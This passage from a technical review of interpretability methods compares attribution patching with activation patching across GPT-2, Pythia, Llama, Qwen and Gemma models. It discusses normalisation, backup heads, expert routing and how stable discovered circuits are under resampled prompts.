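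A simplified example shows how this could hide a large effect. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, normalisation divides them by $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, and the output measure is the first number after the division. The clean stream is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1), so patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero for both numbers, so the estimated effect is 0. This is because increasing $x_1$ increases the divisor in proportion, and a tiny change in $x_2$ hardly affects it. If we hold the divisor at its clean value of 1, as RelP and GIM do, the estimate is −1, which is correct.

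Kramár and colleagues expected this problem mainly for large components such as the whole residual stream. The clean and corrupted streams often have similar lengths but point in different directions, as in the example. A patch to one small component changes the direction much less.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the suspicion by removing the nonlinear part of normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they removed one normalisation at a time and continued training after each removal. The resulting version of GPT-2 small predicted text almost as well as a control model that had the same additional training but kept its normalisation, with a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.01.

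They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream before each layer. They added up the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalisation reduced the error. The average difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removal had no clear effect.

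The null result does not mean that the removal failed. Baroni and colleagues also tested direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's direct effect while holding the final divisor fixed. Its error was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% without normalisation. The division therefore had a large effect on some measurements, but not on the accuracy of attribution patching at the place where researchers most expected it to matter. (The 49% error is also a warning that holding the divisor fixed is not always accurate, at least for the logit of a single token.)

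The additional training also changed other parts of the model. In GPT-2 medium, for instance, the first token's activations normally grow to several times the length of the others, but this disappeared when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation. Other operations might have become more nonlinear and offset a real gain from removing it. Baroni and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that softmax and the activation functions cause most of the error.

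Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Subtracting the mean is linear, so RMSNorm has the same kind of nonlinearity as GPT-2's layer normalisation. A similar result is therefore plausible but not established, because the activations may differ in size and Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues did not test models with RMSNorm or attribution patching on individual heads or neurons.

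### Redundant and backup components

Some components can replace others, which creates a problem for both gradient scores and exact patching of single components. The outputs in the table below depend on two components, $a$ and $b$, and patching a component sets it to zero.

| Output | Clean values | Gradient scores for $a$ and $b$ | Effects of patching $a$ or $b$ alone | Effect of patching both |
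|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of $a$ and $b$ | $a=1$, $b=0.9$ | −1 and 0 | −0.1 and 0 | −1 |
| $a+b$, up to a maximum of 1 | $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 |

In the first row, $b$ is a backup that matters only when $a$ fails. The gradient describes small changes around the clean run, where $a$ still works, so $b$ gets a score of zero. Patching $b$ alone also gives zero. In the second row, both methods miss both components, although the output depends entirely on the pair. A more accurate formula for single effects would not help in either case.

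In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind, heads that take over copying the name when the main name movers stop working. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how these backups affect exact patching on IOI. Patching the main name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so ranking heads by these effects would put the backups first. The result also shows that the backups are active in the clean run, since patching them would otherwise have had no effect.

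To expose the role of the main heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components, which they call witnesses, at their clean values during the patch so that the witnesses cannot compensate. The right witnesses are usually unknown, so the researchers average over many randomly chosen sets. The main name movers then had an effect of 1.16, and the backups 0.60.

Averaging over sets takes too many forward passes in a large model, so they also introduce JuntaLearner, which learns which heads have large effects when patched together. It starts with large sets of heads and gradually makes them smaller. They report that it is better than EAP-IG and MAttr at finding heads whose removal damages the chosen task but does little damage to other tasks. However, they introduced the measures of both kinds of damage, and JuntaLearner is usually trained to maximise the damage done by patching a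 set, which favours it on the measure of damage to the chosen task.

Redundancy can also make a group of components look important when no single member is. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of numbers, using ten random seeds. One reversal model did not reach the required accuracy range. Ye ranked each model's 20 components by gradient size and by how much accuracy on longer lists fell when Ye replaced the component's output with mean activations. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

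In the sorting models, the heads that gradients overrated were mostly in the second layer, while the underrated ones were mostly in the last. Removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component. With about 3.5 overrated heads per model, the separate losses would add up to around 11 points, so the joint loss is closer to four times their sum. This still suggests considerable redundancy.

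The overrated heads did matter as a group, so their high gradient scores were not simply mistakes. For sorting, removing two of them lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for two of the underrated "heroes". On the other task, removing two heroes lowered accuracy more, by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for two overrated components.

Ye's experiment is only indirect evidence about attribution patching, because Ye scored heads by the size of the gradient with respect to the model's weights, with no corrupted prompt or activation difference. These gradients were over three times as large in the second layer as in the last, which alone could favour early heads. In a preliminary check on one model, the gradient ranking also correlated negatively (−0.445) with activation patching, but this check used the same weight gradients.

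### Grouped queries, soft-capping and expert routing

Several features of newer models could also distort gradient scores. Zhang and Wang tested models with grouped-query attention and soft-capping, but they did not vary either feature separately, and none of their models uses expert routing. The discussion below is therefore based on how these operations work, not on measurements of attribution error.

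In **grouped-query attention**, several heads share the same keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but eight sets of keys and values, so patching one key changes the attention of four heads. The key's score adds up the effects through all four, so errors from the different heads can accumulate or cancel. The query-key correction can still work if it recomputes the attention weights of every head in the group. Head outputs remain separate, so researchers can score them as before.

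**Soft-capping** limits how large a number can become. Gemma 2 applies it to attention scores and to the output logits, where a logit $x$ becomes $y=30\tanh(x/30)$. The slope is $1-(y/30)^2$, which falls towards zero as the capped logit approaches 30. If the right answer has a capped logit of 24 and the wrong answer has 18, the slopes are 0.36 and 0.64. A component that raises both original logits by the same small amount then lowers the capped logit difference by 0.28 times that amount. Activation patching would show the same effect, because it comes from the output measure and not from an error in the gradient. Measuring the logit difference before the cap avoids the effect.

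**Expert routing**, used in mixture-of-experts models, probably causes the most difficulty. A small network called the router picks only a few MLP blocks, or experts, to run for each token. A patch can change which experts the router picks, making the output jump. The gradient reflects only the experts that ran, so it misses the jump. Averaging gradients over more points, as EAP-IG does, would also miss it, because the jump happens between points and has no slope to sample. Researchers can check for a change of experts during exact patching by recording which ones run before and after each patch.

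## Comparing scores across model families and sizes

Circuit studies label an attention head by its layer and its number within that layer. L4H11 in GPT-2 small attends from each token to the one before it, but the head with the same label in another model may do something else, even if the two models have the same architecture. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 leaves the model's output unchanged on every input. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in training ties a role to a particular number. A Jaccard index between the head lists of two separately trained models is therefore meaningless. Neuron numbers within an MLP block are arbitrary too, but layer numbers are not, because the order of the layers is part of the computation.

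Raw scores don't compare well either, because activations differ in scale. When Zhang and Wang switched from clean to corrupted prompts, the typical head activation moved by 4.81 in Gemma 2 2B and by 0.73 in GPT-2 small. Comparisons between models need quantities that don't depend on labels or units:

| Quantity | Comparable form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error against activation patching | Error divided by the size or range of the true effects | Depends on the corruption and on which components count |
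| Stability | Overlap between circuits from the same model | Depends on circuit size |
| Depth | Layer number divided by the number of layers | The same role can occur at different depths |
| Composition | Share of MLP blocks in the circuit and in the model | The number of MLP blocks limits the share |
| Function | Tests of what a head does, such as copying names | Misses roles that nobody has written a test for |

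Relative depth is a weak basis for comparing models because heads with similar functions can be at different depths, even in two models with 12 layers each. Counting from zero, GPT-2 small's main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. But Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M that acted as a name mover for part of the model's training.

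### Error by model and task

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on three tasks. They took the five heads with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of their scores, and divided the result by the range of true effects. If the true effects run from −1 to 3 and the five errors average 0.8, the error is 20%.

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual recall |
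|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | (7.4%) | 51.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |

Error varies more between IOI and factual recall than between models. In each of the four models with results on both tasks, the error on factual recall is 2.7 to 3.1 times the error on IOI. Within each task, the highest error among these models is only about one and a half times the lowest.

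The choice of model still seems to matter somewhat. The four models rank in the same order on both tasks, with Qwen the most accurate, followed by Gemma, Llama and Pythia. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 24. The ranking doesn't follow model size, because Llama-3.1-8B is the largest but ranks third, ahead of only the smallest, Pythia-410M.

However, the order depends on how one summarises the errors. The median error over all heads, mostly on factual prompts, was 4.1% in Pythia-410M, 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia therefore had the smallest median error of the three, although it had the largest error for the top five heads. The error for the top five matters more for building a circuit.

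An easier measure to interpret is the share of the true top five heads that attribution patching also puts in its top five. On IOI, this share was 78–88% in the four models that Zhang and Wang tested this way. On factual recall, it was 31–47% in three models, so the method missed more than half of the most important heads on a typical prompt.

Zhang and Wang also averaged each head's scores over all prompts, ranked the heads by these averages and compared this ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of heads that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Gemma 2 2B, τ was higher on factual recall (0.72) than on IOI (0.65), even though the error on factual recall was three times as large. For IOI, τ was 0.57 in GPT-2 small (144 heads), 0.35 in Pythia-410M (384 heads) and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads). τ may be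 lower in models with more heads partly because more of their heads have almost no effect, and the order of those heads is mostly noise.

### What else differs between the cells

The tasks also differ in how Zhang and Wang corrupted the inputs. They swapped names for IOI but replaced one token with a random one for the other two tasks, which might account for part of the large error on factual recall.

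Their other tests show that changing the corruption can matter more than changing the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the median error for heads was 7.4% with random tokens, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zeros. On IOI, the corruption even determined which of two models looked better:

| Replacement activation | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 4.9% | 13.3% |
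| Zero | 13.2% | 9.4% |

The greater-than column is the hardest to trust. Zhang and Wang describe replacing the token at position 3, which in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" is a word near the start, not the year. In a footnote, however, they say the task requires patching the two-digit number. If the first description is right, the corrupted prompt still contains the original year, and the scores do not measure the greater-than task.

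Tokenizers cause a further problem on this task. Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, so its entry is in brackets. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so "1741" becomes "174" and "1". The Llama entry may therefore not test the same behaviour as the GPT-2 one. Excluding these two entries leaves only GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M in the column.

The models also differed in training data, number of layers and heads, activation function and kind of attention. Zhang and Wang acknowledge in their checklist that they did not run a controlled comparison of architectures.

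Comparisons within one family remove some of these differences. Pythia-2.8B has about seven times as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but the median error for neurons before their activation function was about 35% in both. In the Gemma 2 family, the top-five error on factual recall was higher in the larger model (60.8% against 51.7%). Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but neither is evidence that gradient scores become more accurate with size. Someone starting work on a new model should patch a sample of its components on the task they are studying, because the model's family and parameter count are poor guides to the error.

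### MLP blocks in circuits

Model families also seem to differ in what their circuits contain. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the components in the two Gemma 2 models but at most 41% in Llama-3.2-3B. This difference may not mean that Gemma relies on MLP blocks and Llama on attention heads.

Much of this difference comes from the number of attention heads per layer. Gemma 2 2B has only eight, so a circuit with 10% of its components can consist entirely of MLP blocks. In a model with more heads per layer, a circuit of the same proportion has more components than the model has MLP blocks, so it must include some attention heads.

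| Model | Components | MLP blocks | Places in a 10% circuit | Highest possible MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 26 | 23 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 700 | 28 | 70 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,188 | 36 | 119 | 30% |

Llama's 41% is about as high as it could be. (It can slightly exceed the limit in the table because a task's circuit contains only recurring components and can have fewer than 70.) EAP-IG seems to have put nearly all of the MLP blocks into at least one of the Llama circuits, much as it did in Gemma.

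Dividing the MLP share of the circuit by the MLP share of the model doesn't solve the problem, because the results, about 8 to 9 for the Gemma models and 10 for Llama, are close to the highest values possible for those models. It would be better to compare smaller circuits. Li and Subramani also extracted circuits from the top 1% of components, which is two components in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 in Qwen3-4B. At that size, a circuit in any of the three models could consist entirely of MLP blocks. Two components are very few, though, so 3% may be a better choice. Gemma's circuit would then have seven components, and the circuits in the other two models could still consist entirely of MLP blocks.

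The mix of components in a circuit also depends on the attribution formula. Li and Subramani found that circuits from both EAP-IG and RelP contained more MLP blocks than expected from the number of such blocks in the model, but EAP-IG's circuits for Gemma contained by far the most. Comparisons between model families should therefore use at least two formulas.

Finding many MLP blocks in a circuit is also weak evidence of how the model performs the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks, half of all those in the model. The other three were attention heads. One of them, L4H10, attended 7.9 times as much to the marker that opens the text as to the rest of the prompt. Many language models have such heads, known as attention sinks, so finding them in two model families would not be evidence that both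 solve a task in the same way.

### Are circuits less stable in larger models?

Méloux and colleagues conclude that they are. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and on two versions of Llama 3.2 with about ten times as many. The results for IOI in GPT-2 small and the base version of Llama-3.2-1B only partly support this conclusion.

| Change between runs | Jaccard index, GPT-2 | Jaccard index, Llama | Circuit error, GPT-2 | Circuit error, Llama |
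|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Generating new datasets | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Llama's circuits were much less stable than GPT-2's when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts, but almost as stable under the other two changes. The large gap appears only in the runs where Llama's circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer on two thirds of the prompts. Resampling alone seems unlikely to raise this error rate from about 0.15 to 0.66, so the runs may also have differed in another way, such as circuit size.

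Circuit size affects the Jaccard index, because a single changed edge matters more in a small circuit. With plain EAP, the IOI circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama model had only three edges, so replacing one would reduce the index to 0.5. With EAP-IG, the IOI circuit had seven edges in Llama-3.2-1B, where one replacement reduces the index to 0.75, and 20 in GPT-2 small, where one replacement reduces it to 0.90. If the circuits kept these sizes under resampling, the average index of 0.39 for Llama would correspond to about three replaced edges, and the average of 0.67 for GPT-2 to about four. Three edges are a much larger share of Llama's circuit than four are of GPT-2's, so the instability is real, but it may come from the size of the circuit rather than the size of the model.

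The other two tasks don't settle the question. For subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small had an index of 1.00 under resampling, compared with 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B. But GPT-2's circuit usually consisted of a single edge, so its score means only that the same edge ranked first every time. Méloux and colleagues also report a KL divergence of exactly zero and an error of 8% for these circuits, which can both be right only if the zero is rounded. For greater-than, they give no stability results for GPT-2 small. Llama's index on that task was 0.42, so its average over all tasks is lower partly because it includes a difficult task that GPT-2's average leaves out.

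Tigges and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Pythia family. Their models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and had the same training data, which makes this a better test of size than comparing GPT-2 with Llama. They ran EAP-IG on four tasks at many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. They compared the components in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints, giving more recent checkpoints more weight. In larger models, circuits generally had a higher average overlap with earlier ones and fewer sudden changes.

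Tigges and colleagues changed the model's weights and kept the prompts fixed, so their result does not directly contradict the one for Llama. A circuit could stay the same throughout training and still depend heavily on which prompts the researcher sampled.

Circuit size could also explain part of the trend in the Pythia models. Larger Pythia models had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and number of components, depending on the task. In a larger circuit, each replaced component reduces the Jaccard index by less. The model with the larger circuit was more stable in both studies, although it was the smaller model in one and usually the larger model in the other. Neither study separates the effect of model size from that of circuit size, so the evidence does not show that circuits become more or less stable as models grow.

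One way to separate them is to compare circuits with the same number of edges, then circuits of equal faithfulness. Reporting the overlap expected by chance also helps. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of a model's components have a Jaccard index of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for a tenth of the components but 0.33 for half of them. A small model may need a larger fraction of its components to reach 80% of its performance, which would raise its overlap by chance alone.

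### Changes during training

Component labels stay meaningful across checkpoints of the same training run because each head develops from its own earlier state, so Tigges and colleagues could follow individual heads as Pythia-160M trained on 300 billion tokens. The name mover in layer 4 took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as numbers or days, also lost its role as a head in the last layer took on more of this behaviour. Performance on the tasks stayed nearly the same while these heads changed roles.

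To check whether the model still solved indirect object identification (IOI) in the same way, researchers measured how much of the behaviour depended on each step of the known mechanism. For the last step, they removed the heads with the expected roles and divided the effect by that of removing all the heads that could have contributed. This ratio stayed above 70% once the circuit had formed, and the scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. The scores did not shift dramatically across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Other mechanisms may therefore operate alongside the known one, especially in the earlier steps.

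Comparing signed effects across model families can make heads that do much the same thing look like opposites. Copy suppression heads, for example, lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small, they work against the right answer on IOI because they lower the probability of the right name. In Pythia, they help because both names are already likely by that point and the heads mostly lower the probability of the wrong one, which appears twice.

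Stability between checkpoints is also different from consistency between examples. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training and measured the share of each example's circuit made up of components that recurred across examples. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The early figures may be weak evidence of how the model performs the tasks, because its accuracy was around chance for most of training. An attribution method returns a consistent list of components even if the model has not yet learned the behaviour, so researchers should check accuracy before making any claim about a circuit.

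### Same architecture, different weights

Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture but different weights. Méloux and colleagues found similar stability in the two overall, but the results for the greater-than task varied considerably.

| Change between runs | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Generating new datasets | 0.74 | 0.51 |
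| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The base model was more stable on new datasets by 0.23, and the instruction-tuned model was more stable on paraphrases by 0.21. Architecture can't explain either gap. The 0.28 difference between GPT-2 small and Llama on resampled IOI prompts is not much larger, so a single pair of models is weak evidence for an effect of architecture.

Retraining a model from a new random seed can also change how accurate its gradient rankings are. In Ye's small sorting transformers, which differed only in their seed, gradient size was a much better guide to real importance in some models than in others. This is only indirect evidence about attribution patching, but it shows why comparing architectures requires more than one trained model of each.

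### How to isolate architecture

A convincing experiment would train models that differ in only one feature, with several random seeds for each version. To test whether gated MLP blocks make gradient scores less accurate than GELU blocks do, for example, the models would differ only in their MLP blocks.

1. **Match the models.** Use the same tokenizer, training text and number of layers and heads. A gated block has three weight matrices instead of two, so it needs two thirds as many neurons to have the same number of parameters.
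2. **Match the behaviour.** Use only prompts that every model answers correctly, and check that the models have similar logit differences.
3. **Cross tasks with corruptions.** Run each task with both name or number swaps and random tokens, so that a difference between tasks can't come from the corruption.
4. **Measure real effects.** Patch every head and MLP block, and a random sample of neurons from each block. With models the size of GPT-2 small, this takes little compute compared with training.
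5. **Compare circuits of equal size and of equal faithfulness.** Report the overlap within each model, because the labels don't correspond between models.
6. **Compare architectures with seeds.** The difference between the two versions has to be large relative to the variation among models of the same version.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. If the error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, five models of each architecture give a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/5}\approx1.9$ points for the difference. The two architectures would have to differ by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level. The errors on IOI in Zhang and Wang's grid span only 7.5 points, so an experiment with fewer seeds could easily miss a difference of realistic size.

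Training ten models is expensive for many research groups. A cheaper option is to change one operation in an existing model, then give it and an unmodified copy the same additional training, as Baroni and colleagues did when they removed layer normalisation. This controls for the original training data and starting weights, although the rest of the model can adapt to the change. To study the effect of size, researchers could instead measure attribution error across the whole Pythia family with one task and one corruption. The models share their training data, but depth, width and the number of heads all change with size, so this would show whether size matters but not which of the three is responsible.

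## Variation between examples and between samples of data

Attribution scores also vary when the model, the task and the settings stay the same, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Average scores from two different sets of 100 prompts will differ slightly, and that can change whether an edge near the cut-off enters the circuit.

### How much an edge's effect varies between prompts

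Méloux and colleagues patched edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompt pairs for the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks, and calculated each edge's coefficient of variation (CV) across the prompts. The CV was often close to 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with edge attribution patching (EAP).

Exact patching has no approximation error, so its CV of 0.5 reflects real differences in how the model processes the prompts. Some of these differences may only be in strength. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that the highest-scoring edges have much higher scores on prompts where the output measure changes a lot between the corrupted and clean versions than on prompts where it changes little, while the other edges' scores are only slightly higher. An edge's effect can therefore double from one prompt to the next even if the model uses the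 same mechanism on both.

Dividing each prompt's scores by the change in the output measure would remove some of this variation, but it would also give enormous weight to prompts on which the measure hardly changes.

### What the gradient adds

Méloux and colleagues interpret the higher CV of EAP as approximation noise on top of the natural variation. Their own measurements suggest something slightly different. EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, as well as a smaller mean. Independent noise would have increased the standard deviation and left the mean unchanged. The CV rose because the mean shrank more than the standard deviation did, as in this invented example:

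| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| EAP score | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

Saturated attention could produce this pattern if a head attends almost entirely to one position on the first three prompts and spreads its attention more evenly on the fourth.

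A better formula can reduce the gradient error but not the real variation between examples, so even a perfect formula would leave a CV of about 0.5. Using more prompts doesn't remove the gradient error. In the example, more prompts would bring the average EAP score closer to 0.25, but the true value is 1.00.

A researcher can find out which problem is larger by patching the edges near the cut-off to measure their exact effects on the same prompts. For 40 edges and 100 prompt pairs, this takes only 4,000 forward passes. If the exact effects vary as much as the scores do, changing the formula is unlikely to make the circuit more stable.

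### Why a small error can change the circuit

The standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample of prompts to another. For $n$ independent prompts, its size relative to the average is

$$\text{relative standard error}=\frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 prompts, the relative standard error is 10% if the coefficient of variation is 1 and 5% if it is 0.5. Halving either error takes four times as many prompts.

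An error of 10% hardly matters for an edge far above the cut-off. But suppose the circuit has room for one more edge, and the candidates are edge A, with a true average score of 1.00, and edge B, with 0.95. If both have a CV of 1, their standard errors with 100 prompts are 0.100 and 0.095. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{0.100^2+0.095^2}\approx 0.138.$$

The true difference of 0.05 is much smaller than this, so B ranks above A in 36% of samples. Two researchers who each draw 100 prompts would choose different edges 46% of the time. The table shows how the chance of ranking B above A falls as the number of prompts increases.

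| Prompts | CV of 0.5 (as with exact patching) | CV of 1 (as with EAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 36% |
| 400 | 7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |

Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 515 prompts with a CV of 0.5 and about 2,060 with a CV of 1.

These figures assume that the two scores vary independently. If both rise and fall with the strength of the behaviour, much of the variation cancels out when we compare them. With 100 prompts and a CV of 1, a correlation of 0.8 lowers the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order from 36% to 21%. The CV of single edges can therefore make their ranking look less stable than it is.

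The rule for building the circuit can make a swap more damaging. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the highest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until a path connects the input to the output. Researchers usually also remove dead ends in such searches, meaning edges that carry no signal from the input or don't lead to the output. Many of the final circuits had fewer than 30 edges, so Méloux and colleagues presumably removed dead ends too.

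Suppose a circuit includes a path from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to an attention head, then to the output. If the middle edge falls just below the cut-off and nothing else connects the block and the head to the rest of the circuit, the other two edges become dead ends. One swap in the ranking then removes all three edges. The size of the circuit can also change from sample to sample, because the search stops only when it finds a complete path.

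### The bootstrap and fresh datasets

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the finished circuits vary. From a dataset of $n$ prompts, they drew $n$ prompts with replacement, so each resample contained on average about 63% of the original prompts, some of them more than once. They ran EAP-IG on each resample and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They recommend at least 100 resamples, which gives 4,950 pairs.

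They also generated several independent datasets for each task and compared the circuits from those.

| Task and model | Jaccard index, bootstrap | Jaccard index, fresh datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, fresh datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
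| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **Average** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.440** | **0.300** |

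The two averages cover the same eight combinations of task and model, since both lack results for greater-than in GPT-2 small. Both include GPT-2's circuit for subject-verb agreement, which usually has only one edge. Without that circuit, they fall to 0.50 and 0.76. The average for paraphrased prompts, 0.799, covers only five combinations, so it is not directly comparable with them.

The direction of the gap is surprising. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges depend on the particular sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the data. But the bootstrap simulates drawing new datasets of the same size from the same source, so average scores should differ about as much between two resamples as between two fresh datasets.

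If anything, the bootstrap circuits should be more alike than circuits from fresh datasets, because all the resamples share the peculiarities of the original dataset. For example, if no edge had any real effect, the rankings would be pure noise. Fresh datasets would then produce unrelated rankings, but resamples of one dataset would still produce similar ones, because an edge that scored high in the original by luck would tend to score high in each resample.

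The prompts in the two experiments therefore probably differed in number or kind. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues describe using both a ready-made dataset and a generator. If they resampled the ready-made dataset and used the generator for the fresh datasets, the results come from different prompts. About 95% of the gap between the two average errors comes from IOI, which supports this explanation.

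On the other two tasks the errors are similar, but fresh datasets still gave more similar circuits than resampling did wherever a difference was possible. Larger fresh datasets would explain this, because quadrupling a dataset's size halves the standard error. So the gap is not good evidence that circuits are more robust to new data than to resampling.

The errors also don't measure whether a circuit works on new prompts, because Méloux and colleagues evaluated each circuit on the same data they had used to find it. They interpret the high bootstrap error as a failure to generalise to small changes in the data, but an error of 0.69 means the circuit performed poorly even on those data.

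### What an average Jaccard index can hide

An average index of 0.5 could mean that every pair of circuits has an index of 0.5, in which case the circuit's edge list is uncertain. It could also mean that the method switches between two quite different circuits across resamples. If half the resamples give one circuit and half give another with no edges in common, about half the pairs have an index of 1 and the rest have an index of 0.

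Some of the GPT-2 small results had several peaks, as the second case would produce. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the index had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs of circuits must have been much more alike than others. Méloux and colleagues note that several peaks could mean that distinct circuits meet the selection criteria equally well, or only that a few edges are close to the cut-off. A histogram of the index is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

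Counting how often each edge appears helps too, because it shows which parts of the circuit recur. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, 231 appeared in at least 10% of them, and 94 in at least 30%. Their list of the most frequent edges has four above 80%:

- From the MLP block in layer 10 to the output (92%)
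- From the MLP block in layer 9 to the one in layer 10 (89%)
- From L9H9 to the output (84%)
- From the MLP block in layer 3 to the one in layer 4 (83%)

The circuits came from a small part of the model, but very few edges appeared in nearly all of them. Méloux and colleagues varied the formula, the intervention and other settings as well as the data, so these counts show more variation than resampling alone would cause. Counting edges only across bootstrap circuits would let a researcher report the reliable edges separately from the doubtful ones.

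### Whether conductance makes circuits more repeatable

Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes, gives more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000 for each task and ran circuit discovery on each subset. For each circuit size, they calculated the Jaccard index of each of the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and treated each template separately.

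Conductance gave higher overlap than EAP-IG or about the same. Wu and colleagues plot the gain separately for each model and template and give no overall figure. The conductance circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, so the extra stability doesn't come from choosing the same irrelevant edges every time.

The six indices provide less evidence than six independent values would, because each subset contributes to three of them. One unusual subset can therefore lower half of the values, and the standard deviation of the six does not reliably indicate how much the average would change with four new subsets. The lack of a clear disadvantage for conductance across four models and three tasks is stronger evidence.

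Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to conductance ranking edges in a more principled way, and they describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of conductance. This is plausible, but their theorem is about ranking the branches of a sum correctly on one pair of prompts and does not directly cover how much scores vary between samples. A direct test would compare the CVs of conductance and EAP-IG with that of exact patching on the same prompts. If conductance works by reducing gradient error, its CV should be closer than EAP-IG's to the exact value.

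The overlap in these plots is also not comparable with the bootstrap average of 0.561. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each circuit, kept templates separate and compared circuits with the same target number of edges. These choices all affect the overlap, regardless of the formula.

### Why neurons recur less than heads and MLP blocks

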